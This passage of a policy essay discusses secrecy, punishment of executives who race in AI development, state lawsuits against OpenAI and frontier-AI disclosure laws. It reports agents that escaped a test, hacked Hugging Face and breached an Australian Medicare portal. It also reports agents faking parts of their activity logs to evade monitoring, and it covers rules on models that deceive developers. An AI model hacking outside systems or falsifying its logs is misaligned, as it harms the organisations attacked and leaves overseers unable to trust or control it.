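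Thompson admits that citizens may learn too little for their approval to count as authorisation. Rahul Sagar, in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), also questions whether citizens can detect abuse even under rules they have approved. Somebody has to see a secret to judge whether it is legitimate or just embarrassing, and the official keeping it has a large say in who does. Leaks occasionally let outsiders compare a secret with the reason given for keeping it. Mokrosinska cites Mark Fenster's conclusion that the WikiLeaks and Snowden disclosures did not support the government's claims that the secrecy had been necessary. Leaked documents are among the few secrets that outsiders have been able to check, though they are not a random sample.

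Sagar's doubt is a reason to supplement second-order publicity, not to give it up. In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation that Thompson supervised, Bruno (2017) argues that private actors have duties of transparency as public ones do, but that disclosure alone often fails. Bruno therefore proposes adversarial practices for challenging unjustifiable secrecy. At an AI company, someone who doesn't work for the chief executive could inspect the withheld material and report publicly whether it belongs in the category of secrets that the public agreed to.

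### Necessity as a reason for secrecy

Necessity can also be used to justify secrecy, and the best example is the Manhattan Project. The American public knew nothing about the atomic bomb, and many of the people working on it didn't know what they were making. Gabriel Schoenfeld defends this secrecy by arguing that self-preservation is "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". If the project was necessary for American democracy to survive, then survival outweighed the loss of accountability.

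Dorota Mokrosinska rejects this reasoning in an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026). She thinks it relies on threshold deontology, the view that a moral rule holds regardless of the consequences until they become bad enough to override it. On this view, citizens have a right to know what their government is doing until the threat to national security passes a certain level.

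Her main objection is that the level will keep falling. When an unforeseen threat appears, officials argue that they must lower the level, and they can make the same argument about the next threat. For example, the British government refused to release the minutes of the Cabinet meetings that discussed invading Iraq, using a veto it had reserved for exceptional circumstances. The Information Commissioner observed that the most important Cabinet meetings would always count as exceptional. Her longer 2022 paper adds the example of France, where the government invoked emergency powers after terrorists attacked the Bataclan theatre in Paris in 2015. Within weeks it was using them to ban protests at a United Nations climate summit and put activists under house arrest.

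A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Each company's lowered standard can become the next company's reason to lower its own. The company that benefits from invoking the clause also decides when its condition has been met, unless somebody outside has a say.

Part of Mokrosinska's case goes too far. Following Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, she holds that no rule can specify in advance which circumstances are exceptional, because then they wouldn't be exceptional. But a rule can pick out rare circumstances without making them ordinary, and a threshold that a legislature sets and a court applies will sometimes hold. She also concludes that Thompson's public debate can't authorise secrecy, since necessity can't authorise anything. Thompson could fairly reply that if citizens approve a rule for withholding certain information, the authority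 comes from their approval, and necessity is only their reason for giving it.

She replaces justification with David Owen's idea of vindication. We justify an act with reasons we could have given beforehand, but we vindicate it afterwards, when it remains wrong but the community, all things considered, has no reason to regret it. She thinks dirty hands are permissible in this sense, which doesn't help a leader who wants permission now. Vindication also doesn't permit permanent silence, because a community can't look back on a decision it never finds out about.

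### The three maxims compared

The tests come closest to agreeing on the policy "we keep security details secret". A developer can announce this policy without undermining it. Publishing the details would defeat it, but because thieves and saboteurs would be the ones exploiting them, on Luban's repair this failure is not a sign of injustice. Sidgwick would have no reason to hide the rule, and Thompson's solution fits it almost perfectly, since the public can debate, without seeing any of the details, which kinds a company may withhold.

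Disagreement starts over enforcement. On Sagar's view, outsiders can't tell whether a file marked "security" contains a weakness in the company's defences or an embarrassing test result. The label's meaning also tends to widen. Mokrosinska notes that a British law of 1989 made the security service responsible for safeguarding the country's "economic well-being". A developer that regards its commercial lead as a matter of national security could conclude that it has to publish very little.

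The policy "We understate the danger so that we are not stopped" clearly fails Kant's test, because announcing it would defeat it. People would oppose it because they don't want to bear a danger they haven't accepted. That objection is morally respectable, so the policy still fails under Luban's repair of the test. The company might try to make the policy publishable by wording it more vaguely, as "We describe risks in whatever way leads to the best outcome." But anyone who read that would stop believing the company's risk estimates, so the vague version would defeat itself too. Second-order publicity doesn't justify the policy either. Drivers can agree in advance to Bok's unmarked police cars, but here the deception would corrupt the information the public needed to decide whether to agree.

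Of these writers, only Sidgwick leaves room to call the understatement right. For it to be right, the leader would have to be correct that the risk is worth taking and that a better-informed public would wrongly stop the race. The leader would also need good grounds for thinking that the truth wouldn't come out, and would have to judge all this while standing to benefit from one answer. Under Mokrosinska's framework, the lie would still be wrong even if later generations were glad it had been told.

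The tests give the most different results for racing itself. Company leaders already make the necessity argument in public and are still building, so publicity doesn't obviously defeat the maxim "we build faster than we think safe because a rival would otherwise win". Kant's example of a state that means to strike first suggests that publicity might defeat it if rivals who hear the maxim speed up, but whether they would is a question of fact. Some reasonable people accept the argument, so opposition wouldn't be universal either, and the maxim probably passes.

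An executive can't justify a race decision just by showing that it could be defended in public, because Kant's test was never meant to certify the maxims that pass it. The test is also least informative about people who are hard to stop. Under Thompson's approach, secrecy needs a reason, and the maxim of racing out of necessity contains nothing that would help a competitor build a model. Second-order rules therefore have no secret to protect here, and the company owes the public the decision and its reasons. On Mokrosinska's view, necessity wouldn't give the company authority even if it were fully candid, though candour would let people contest the claim.

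Luban's point about real disclosure also applies to the words "faster than we think safe", which a company will cut first when it writes for the public. If the company acts on a maxim that includes those words but publishes "we build as safely as we can", it hasn't met even the hypothetical test, because it has tested a different maxim from the one it acts on. A leader who expects outsiders to see the internal risk estimates will find it harder to substitute one for the other.

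Kant adds a positive principle that commentators mention less often: a maxim that *needs* publicity to succeed is in harmony with both politics and right. "We will slow down if our rivals do, and we will let them check" is such a maxim, because rivals can't accept an offer they haven't heard. "We must win" doesn't meet this condition, because leaders can act on it successfully in private.

To defend racing in public, a leader would have to say how dangerous they think the present pace is, what pace they would choose without a rival, and what evidence there is that the rival is as close and as careless as the argument requires. Some of that evidence may come from sources the company has to protect. The leader can publish the two judgements about pace even if no disclosure law requires it, because they don't depend on those sources.

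## Should a leader who raced out of necessity accept punishment?

A leader who publishes both judgements about pace has done much to defend the race in public. Michael Walzer would still ask what penalty the leader has accepted, since a person can fully explain a wrong without losing anything.

### Honour and punishment together

On the model of civil disobedience, the leader would accept a penalty that fits the wrong and then be free of it. Walzer adds that the public would have to honour the leader for the good the act did and punish the leader for the bad. He writes that dirty hands "would be no problem" if somebody enforced moral rules this way.

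Nobody punishes the leaders Michael Walzer describes in "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands", largely because they act in an official capacity. He can think of no authority that could take on the task except the priest in the confessional. Company executives are easier to hold accountable because they hold no public office that might shield them, and courts already hear suits against them.

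Walzer wants a penalty even though he can't say who would impose it. Leaders are never certain that they have found the best way to the result they want, so they commit crimes "that they only think ought to be committed". Without a penalty, they may do so too quickly or too often. At the end of the article he suggests denying power and glory to the greatest liars, a milder sanction than Camus's scaffold. An executive who expected to lose a fortune or a job over a decision to race would have a strong reason to check how close the rival really was.

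### Why punish someone for the right decision?

The philosopher Neil Levy accepts that leaders with dirty hands commit serious wrongs, but thinks nobody should punish them. According to de Wijze (2018), in *Punishing “Dirty Hands”*, Levy finds that both of the usual reasons for punishment fail. The first is to prevent the act from being repeated, but if the act really was the best one available, we want the next leader in that position to repeat it. The second is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, but a person who did what they ought to have done seems to deserve praise, and punishing them looks uncomfortably like punishing the innocent. Levy concludes that such leaders are responsible for what they did but not blameworthy, and that leaving them unpunished is the lesser evil.

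De Wijze agrees that neither reason works, but he thinks Levy is wrong to assume that there are no others. He offers three:

- Catharsis: punishment lets the leader acknowledge the wrong publicly, do penance and return to ordinary moral life.
- Recognition of the evil suffered: punishment shows the victims that the community understands what the leader did to them. De Wijze takes this idea from the philosopher Raimond Gaita.
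- Causal responsibility: people should sometimes answer for a terrible event that they helped to cause, even if they didn't intend it.

An executive who denies any wrong has no reason to accept a penalty for the sake of catharsis. Causal responsibility fits an accident, such as a model that escapes its developer's control, better than a deliberate decision to race. Recognition applies best, because the people exposed to the danger have a claim to it whatever the executive feels. But a public finding or compensation might give them that recognition without making anyone suffer.

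Levy's argument about prevention is also weaker for racing than for torture. It assumes that the act was the best available, and in a race nobody knows that at the time. A penalty that leaders expect even if things go well would discourage those with weak evidence of necessity, while those with strong evidence could decide that racing was worth the penalty. But it would not discourage a rival in a country whose courts ignore the matter. If the penalty slowed only the careful company, it would help bring about the outcome that the necessity argument warns against. A penalty on the executive's own wealth or career avoids most of that problem, because the company keeps its computers and staff.

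Leo Zaibert, whose work on punishment de Wijze builds on, argues in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands* (2023) that a justified act can still leave something to answer for, because the reasons against it remain even when better reasons defeat them. He regards punishment itself as a case of dirty hands, since it means making people suffer on purpose, which is bad even when it is justified. He also complains that most readers overlook how much of Walzer's article depends on punishment, and names Levy, de Wijze and Tamar Meisels, who wrote about torture, among the exceptions.

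Walzer ends his article by arguing that we can't punish the leader without dirtying our own hands, and that we must then be punished too. De Wijze worries that guilt would spread until everyone had dirty hands and the term meant nothing. He suggests a threshold, so that only a serious violation dirties the punisher's hands. That threshold seems to solve the problem here, since a court that fines a chief executive after a fair trial has done nothing comparable to torturing a prisoner.

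Zaibert also disagrees with Walzer about the right to avoid positions in which one might have to do terrible things. He thinks nobody has this right when the terrible thing is the only way to prevent something worse, and nobody may enter such a position without a good reason. A founder of a frontier developer who pleads that the race left no choice must therefore also defend the decision to enter it.

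### Breaking the rule in the open

The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed a way to supply the authority that Walzer couldn't find. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Gross worried that governments stretch the law to cover an emergency and never shrink it back, so he would leave the rule as it is. An official who believes that only breaking it will prevent a catastrophe should break it, admit this openly and wait for the public's verdict. Citizens can ratify the act afterwards, for example through a pardon, a law granting immunity, a jury's acquittal or re-election, or they can condemn it through prosecution, a civil suit or removal from office. Because the official can't be sure which will happen, breaking the rule is worth the risk only when the case for it is strong.

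In 1861 President Lincoln enlarged the army without Congress's authority, told Congress that he had trusted it to ratify what he had done, and got its approval that August. He faced no penalty. On Gross's model, a leader may owe nothing once the public approves, whereas Walzer would want some penalty even for an act that everyone is glad of.

The model doesn't transfer easily to AI companies, because racing usually breaks no law. But a developer can openly break its own safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards each danger requires before it trains or releases an AI model. It could announce the breach, give its evidence about the rival, and agree in advance to accept the judgment of a legislature or an independent panel. Competitor clauses instead write the exception into the framework, so a company that relaxes its safeguards is still following its rules, and the public has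 no breach to judge. Gross wanted to keep emergency exceptions out of the law for much the same reason.

A public verdict after the fact also has weaknesses. People enjoying the benefits of a successful race will tend to be lenient, and by then the company may be too rich or too useful to condemn.

### A wrong that may never do any harm

The tortured prisoner in Walzer's example suffers whether or not the police find the bombs, but if a company races and nothing goes wrong, it is hard to identify a victim. Merleau-Ponty held that a good result ends the guilt, which would clear the leader completely. Walzer calls this view "a kind of delayed utilitarianism" and replies that it turns politics into gambling, and that a gambler's anxiety has little moral interest and does little to prevent terrible crimes.

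Zaibert mentions, for another purpose, a historical case that shows how much Merleau-Ponty's view makes guilt depend on luck. The Nazis put Chaim Rumkowski in charge of the Jewish ghetto in Łódź, where he helped deport people in the belief that he was preventing something worse. Historians still disagree about whether he was a collaborator or a hero, and Zaibert doesn't take a side. On Merleau-Ponty's view, Rumkowski's guilt would depend on how fast the Allied armies advanced. Łódź was the last ghetto that the Nazis liquidated, and Zaibert notes that if the war had ended a few months earlier, Rumkowski might have got the credit for saving many thousands of people.

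If Walzer is right, the leader does wrong by exposing people to the danger, even if no harm follows. The law already treats some risks this way. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed an offence. "Racing" is too vague to define as a crime, but a decision to train or release a particular model on a particular date is specific enough. The offence would be accepting more danger than the leader would otherwise have thought acceptable in order to beat a rival. Most of the evidence needed to prove the offence would be in the two judgements about pace that a candid leader would publish.

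A determinate penalty is harder to find. If a decision raises the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it causes 8 million expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive, and no penalty on one person could be proportionate to that. Zaibert doubts in general that moral life is simple enough for determinate crimes and determinate penalties, and his doubt is most persuasive here. A penalty could still mark the act as wrong and make the next leader more careful.

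Punishment also has to come in time. If the disaster these leaders describe happens, there may be no court left to hear the case, and a smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company before it had compensated more than a few victims. The threat of later punishment is therefore weakest for the worst outcomes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. Courts could then make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Another approach would be to impose the penalty when the decision is made, for instance by making executives give up shares whenever they cite a rival to justify relaxing a safeguard.

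### Many hands

Thousands of people contribute to an AI race. Researchers train the models, investors fund them, governments encourage the work, and each competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands" is that when many people contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

One solution is to hold only the organisation responsible. It has the money to compensate victims and the power to reform itself, and nobody has to single out an individual unfairly. Thompson objects that individuals bear the consequences anyway. When a company pays a fine, the cost falls on its owners and perhaps its staff, many of whom had no say in the decision.

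Thompson prefers to hold individuals responsible, and to accept fewer excuses from them than we would in private life. Officials who plead ignorance can still be responsible if mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they did not foresee exactly which subordinate would make which mistake. His example is an organisation with strong incentives to finish as fast as possible, where the risk to safety predictably rises. An executive who publicly argues that the company must hurry because of a rival has described those incentives, and would find it hard to claim later that the missed tests came as a surprise. Thompson adds that officials can be responsible for how they designed the institution, which would include a chief executive's decision about who may delay a release.

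Sometimes a decision can be traced to one leader. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model. OpenAI then allegedly moved the launch of its own model, GPT-4o, to the day before Google's and tested it for one week instead of several months. When safety staff asked for more time, the complaint alleges, Altman personally overruled them. Florida would have to prove this, and it takes much of its account of Altman from press reports. But if the account is true, it is clear who decided to release GPT-4o, even though many people worked on it.

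### Which penalties reach an executive

| Sanction | Whom it reaches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public censure | The executive | It costs only reputation |
| Loss of office | The executive | The board must act, and must be able to make it last |
| Forfeited shares or pay | The executive | It needs a contract or rule that covers the conduct |
| Civil fines | Usually the company, sometimes its officers | Most punish deception or unfair practices |
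| Damages for harm | The company, and officers who took part in the wrong | Someone must usually have suffered harm, and insurers or the company may pay |
| Criminal punishment | Either | Racing is not in itself a crime |

OpenAI has tested loss of office as a penalty. According to Florida's complaint, Altman became chief executive in 2019 on the condition that he would resign if two colleagues, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, thought it necessary. This comes close to agreeing to a penalty in advance and letting others decide when it is due. In November 2023 the board fired Altman for not being candid with it. Within three days Microsoft had hired him and nearly all of OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow. The staff's threat helped undo the sanction, and the next day he was chief executive again, with a new board. Sutskever, who had given the board memos about Altman's conduct, later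 testified that he thought OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

Forfeiting equity would be a particularly fitting punishment for leaders who plead necessity. If they race only because somebody worse would otherwise win, they can give up their profits without giving up anything they say they are racing for. Existing rules don't require this. American stock-exchange rules make listed companies recover bonuses from executives after misstated accounts, but not after a reckless release. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, which would bring it under those rules.

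Fines for false safety statements under the newer AI laws fall on the developer, but older consumer laws can also reach individuals. Florida's lets courts hold officers liable if they directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a legal commentary by theinnovationattorney. The maximum fine is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the defendant should have known the conduct was deceptive or unfair. If a court counted a million violations, the maximum would total $10 billion. That is less than 1 per cent of the $1.4 trillion valuation Texas gives OpenAI in a similar suit, so the company could treat it as a cost of business, but it would ruin almost any individual.

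Criminal law can hold executives liable for offenses they did not personally carry out. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, because rats had contaminated food in one of its warehouses and he had the authority to prevent it. He was fined $250. But the legislature had made it a crime to store food in such conditions, and no similar law covers the pace of AI development. Florida opened a criminal investigation related to OpenAI, but according to ConsumerAffairs (2026), it concerns whether ChatGPT played a role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

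### The state suits against OpenAI

At least ten state attorneys general sued OpenAI between June and October 2026. Florida sued first, on 1 June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, and Texas followed on 23 October. All of these suits centre on the claim that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not, especially for children.

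Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, presented the case as one about racing. He accused Altman of having "chosen the AI race" over children's safety when he announced it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). In the complaint, the state treats the race as the motive, attributing the harms to an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes", and cites the GPT-4o launch as evidence of carelessness. None of the ten counts is for racing itself. They cover unfair, unconscionable and deceptive trade practices, violations of children's privacy, negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Nine are against both Altman and OpenAI, and the fraud count is against OpenAI alone.

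The defective design count comes closest to punishing a risk. In it, Florida argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, and it includes human extinction among those dangers, which it says the defendants themselves foresaw. It also lists harms it calls more immediate, including deaths, addiction and cognitive decline. A court could easily decide the case on those harms without considering extinction.

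The October suits are similar. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states accuse the company of rushing out releases without enough safety testing and of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Idaho used the strongest language, writing of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, after one of them hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. This count brings the courts closer to how OpenAI develops its models, rather than what it tells its customers. A coalition of attorneys general had earlier demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind the breach until it could show that they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General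 Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

Texas also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, calls an unusual move. The state is seeking fines and an order requiring OpenAI to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models. Of the remedies the states have requested, that order would probably do the most to slow a race, but it would slow only OpenAI. Elsewhere, the focus on Altman himself is mostly rhetorical. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) has Altman's name in its title, but the subpoena it announces requires answers from OpenAI.

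Florida attributes the race to greed, so it doesn't address the argument that a worse company or country would otherwise get there first. A court may never have to decide whether that argument is true. Much of the states' case concerns deception, so it would be weaker against a company that raced just as fast but warned everyone honestly. Walzer would want that company penalized too. Executives may even learn from the suits to say less, since Texas's suit opens with Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though "there'll be great companies" in the meantime.

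The people seeking these penalties have interests of their own. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, sued OpenAI during a close race for the US Senate, and that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was helping to finance the campaign. A judge can still assess the evidence fairly, but Paxton is hardly the impartial authority that Walzer said was missing.

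### What the companies say about liability

OpenAI answered the Texas suit by saying that it works with experts to reduce risks and wants policies for "the entire AI industry - not just one company". A company in a race could reasonably want that, since a common rule wouldn't put it behind its rivals. OpenAI's response doesn't address whether Altman should be personally liable. When Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, he said the law protecting online platforms from suits over their users' posts was not the right framework for AI and that a new approach was needed. He did not propose a penalty for executives.

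In a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, Anthropic asked legislators to greatly narrow what the state could penalise before any harm occurred, and to rely more on holding companies liable for catastrophes they caused. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the law should not prescribe them in detail. This is a sensible objection to detailed rules. But this kind of liability applies to the company, and only after harm occurs, so it would not penalise a leader whose gamble succeeded, and nobody could collect damages after the worst failure.

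## What must developers disclose about the risks they run?

Liability after a catastrophe comes too late for anyone who would have objected to the risk beforehand. To object in time, people have to know what a company is doing, and several legislatures now require frontier developers to disclose part of it. A developer could disclose four things:

- how likely it thinks its models are to cause a catastrophe
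- the evidence for that estimate
- the incidents in which its models have already escaped control
- the part that competition played in its decision to accept the risk

Companies have to disclose something about the first three. No law directly covers the role of competition, the item that would show the public that a company is racing.

### The laws and their status

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with every new model. Such frameworks used to be voluntary. Companies still write their own, but breaking them is now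 an offence.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a similar law, in December 2025. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that, according to the consultancy KPMG, builds on the other two and adds new requirements.

The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how their developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

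| Law | Status in December 2026 | Open to the public | For officials only | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Incident reports, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
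| EU AI Act and code | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk | Full frameworks, model reports and serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and SB 53 gives way to federal law where they conflict. Duball reported in October that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump laid out (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

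*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi (2026) and a dozen others, explains the reasoning behind the Californian approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and officials then check the disclosures. This avoids the detailed rules that Anthropic objected to in 2024, but it works only if officials can check what companies tell them.

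### The estimate of the risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Companies choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results.

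A company can do all this without saying how likely it thinks a disaster is. It can report that a model stayed below a threshold, or that the model crossed one and received extra safeguards. It does not have to estimate the danger from its whole programme or from the race. Anthropic, for example, can comply with SB 53 without saying whether it agrees with Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction.

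The public also learns less about models that companies keep for internal use, because the duty to publish a report begins when a company makes a model available to others. The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months, and the law exempts this summary from public records requests. An earlier draft of the bill would have made these assessments public, but late amendments removed that requirement, according to the California Legislature's analysis. This matters for racing because a company can use its newest models to speed up its own research before anyone outside has seen them.

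The European code comes closer to what a public defence of racing would need. A developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead, including whether it took outside advice. But the developer gives this explanation to the EU's AI Office, and citizens are entitled at most to a summary.

Anthropic has promised more than the law requires. Since February 2026, its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has committed it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is meant to describe what the models can do, how they might cause harm and what the safeguards achieve, and to judge the overall risk. Anthropic published a redacted Risk Report in August 2026.

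Developers often state such judgements in words rather than numbers. In a 2025 report, Anthropic described the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work as very low but not completely negligible. That could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million, which is an enormous difference for a harm that might reach everybody. A number would also be uncertain, but readers could compare it with the number in the next report and with the risks they accept from aircraft or nuclear plants.

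Redactions are legitimate in principle. SB 53 allows developers to redact the documents it requires to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. This is close to Thompson's second-order publicity, since an elected legislature debated and approved the grounds for secrecy. But the law doesn't require anyone to regularly compare the redacted and full versions, so Sagar's doubt about whether outsiders can detect abuse applies here too.

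SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that understated the danger to avoid being stopped would break the law, unless it could show that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A drawback of the ban is that companies can comply most safely by saying nothing. The compulsory reports reduce that temptation on the subjects they cover, but a chief executive can still decline to say what pace would be safe.

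### The evidence behind it

Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose for each new model how much outside evaluators helped assess it and what else the developer did to follow its framework. It only has to publish summaries, so readers mostly see the developer's own conclusions. The bill's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Outside evaluators, including those embedded in the companies, still work by invitation.

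A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, shows how much a company can control even when its framework is legally binding. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the model was the first OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at this rating against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

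OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement.

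OpenAI may have been right about the model, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it when it became inconvenient, and then ran the tests that showed the rule was satisfied. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Even so, the law allowed his group to allege a legal violation rather than only a broken promise.

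The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the question won't reach court unless the office acts. The late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company that has to pay it.

### Incidents

A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 is one of four things:

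1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A developer has 15 days from discovering such an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger. The reports are confidential. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report that combines the information and leaves out the names.

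OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. A state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the first and third categories, and the damage was far too small for the second. The fourth is less clear. The research organisation METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception to avoid monitoring, but the developer is the first to judge whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

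OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and then asked for a stricter law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI's request that SB 53 also cover models still in training or testing, and require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Monitoring matters as much as reporting, because a reporting deadline that runs from discovery doesn't start until the company discovers the incident. OpenAI says it learned of this attack only when Hugging Face told it. In November, the Carnegie report still listed fuller incident reporting among the things California needed to secure.

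OpenAI has since disclosed many more incidents than any of these laws clearly required. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 the company had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own models. These companies deserve some credit, since each disclosure exposes them to lawsuits and criticism from competitors.

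Voluntary disclosure lets a company choose what to include. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company had recently admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents, and of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of messages it had sent to outsiders. The undisclosed incidents may be trivial, but nobody outside the company can tell without a list.

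California brought the case under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation. It also covers deceptive business practices, so the state can argue that OpenAI misled people about its monitoring without showing that any single incident met SB 53's threshold.

The people most affected by an incident may also hear of it late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November. How much of the delay was OpenAI's fault depends on when the company discovered the breach. Either way, SB 53 wouldn't have helped Australia, because it requires companies to report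 to California but not to tell the victim.

Europe's code is stricter, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not anyone was hurt. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU, so the Australian government again would not have been included.

### The influence of rivals

Florida alleges that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google. If SB 53 had been in force then, OpenAI would have had to publish the model's release date and a summary of its risk assessments but, even if the allegation is true, not that it chose the date because of Google or what tests it would have run with more time.

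The European code might lead companies to disclose some of this, since they have to describe how they decided to proceed. A regulator who read that description could ask about rivals, but the code doesn't require companies to mention them.

What companies do publish about competition is mostly conditional. Their competitor clauses say what they might do if a rival behaved badly. The three largest developers have taken different approaches:

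| Framework | Trigger | Conditions | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms this rigorously, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the rival | Promised |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk from AI and presses the US government to regulate | Implied by the acknowledgement |
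| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None specified; adopting the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None specified | Not promised |

OpenAI's is the most demanding of these. In it, OpenAI also promises to share information that supports its claim to be more careful than the rival. The wording may change, because OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack.

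Anthropic's original policy committed it to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and it could relax that commitment only if a rival acted recklessly. The current version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its commitment to delay a dangerous model now applies mainly when the company believes it is ahead, so having close rivals is reason enough not to stop. The new version gives a more candid picture of how a company in a race is likely to behave, but it also makes the necessity argument part of ordinary policy, so Anthropic no longer has to say when the necessity began.

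### Necessity arguments published in advance

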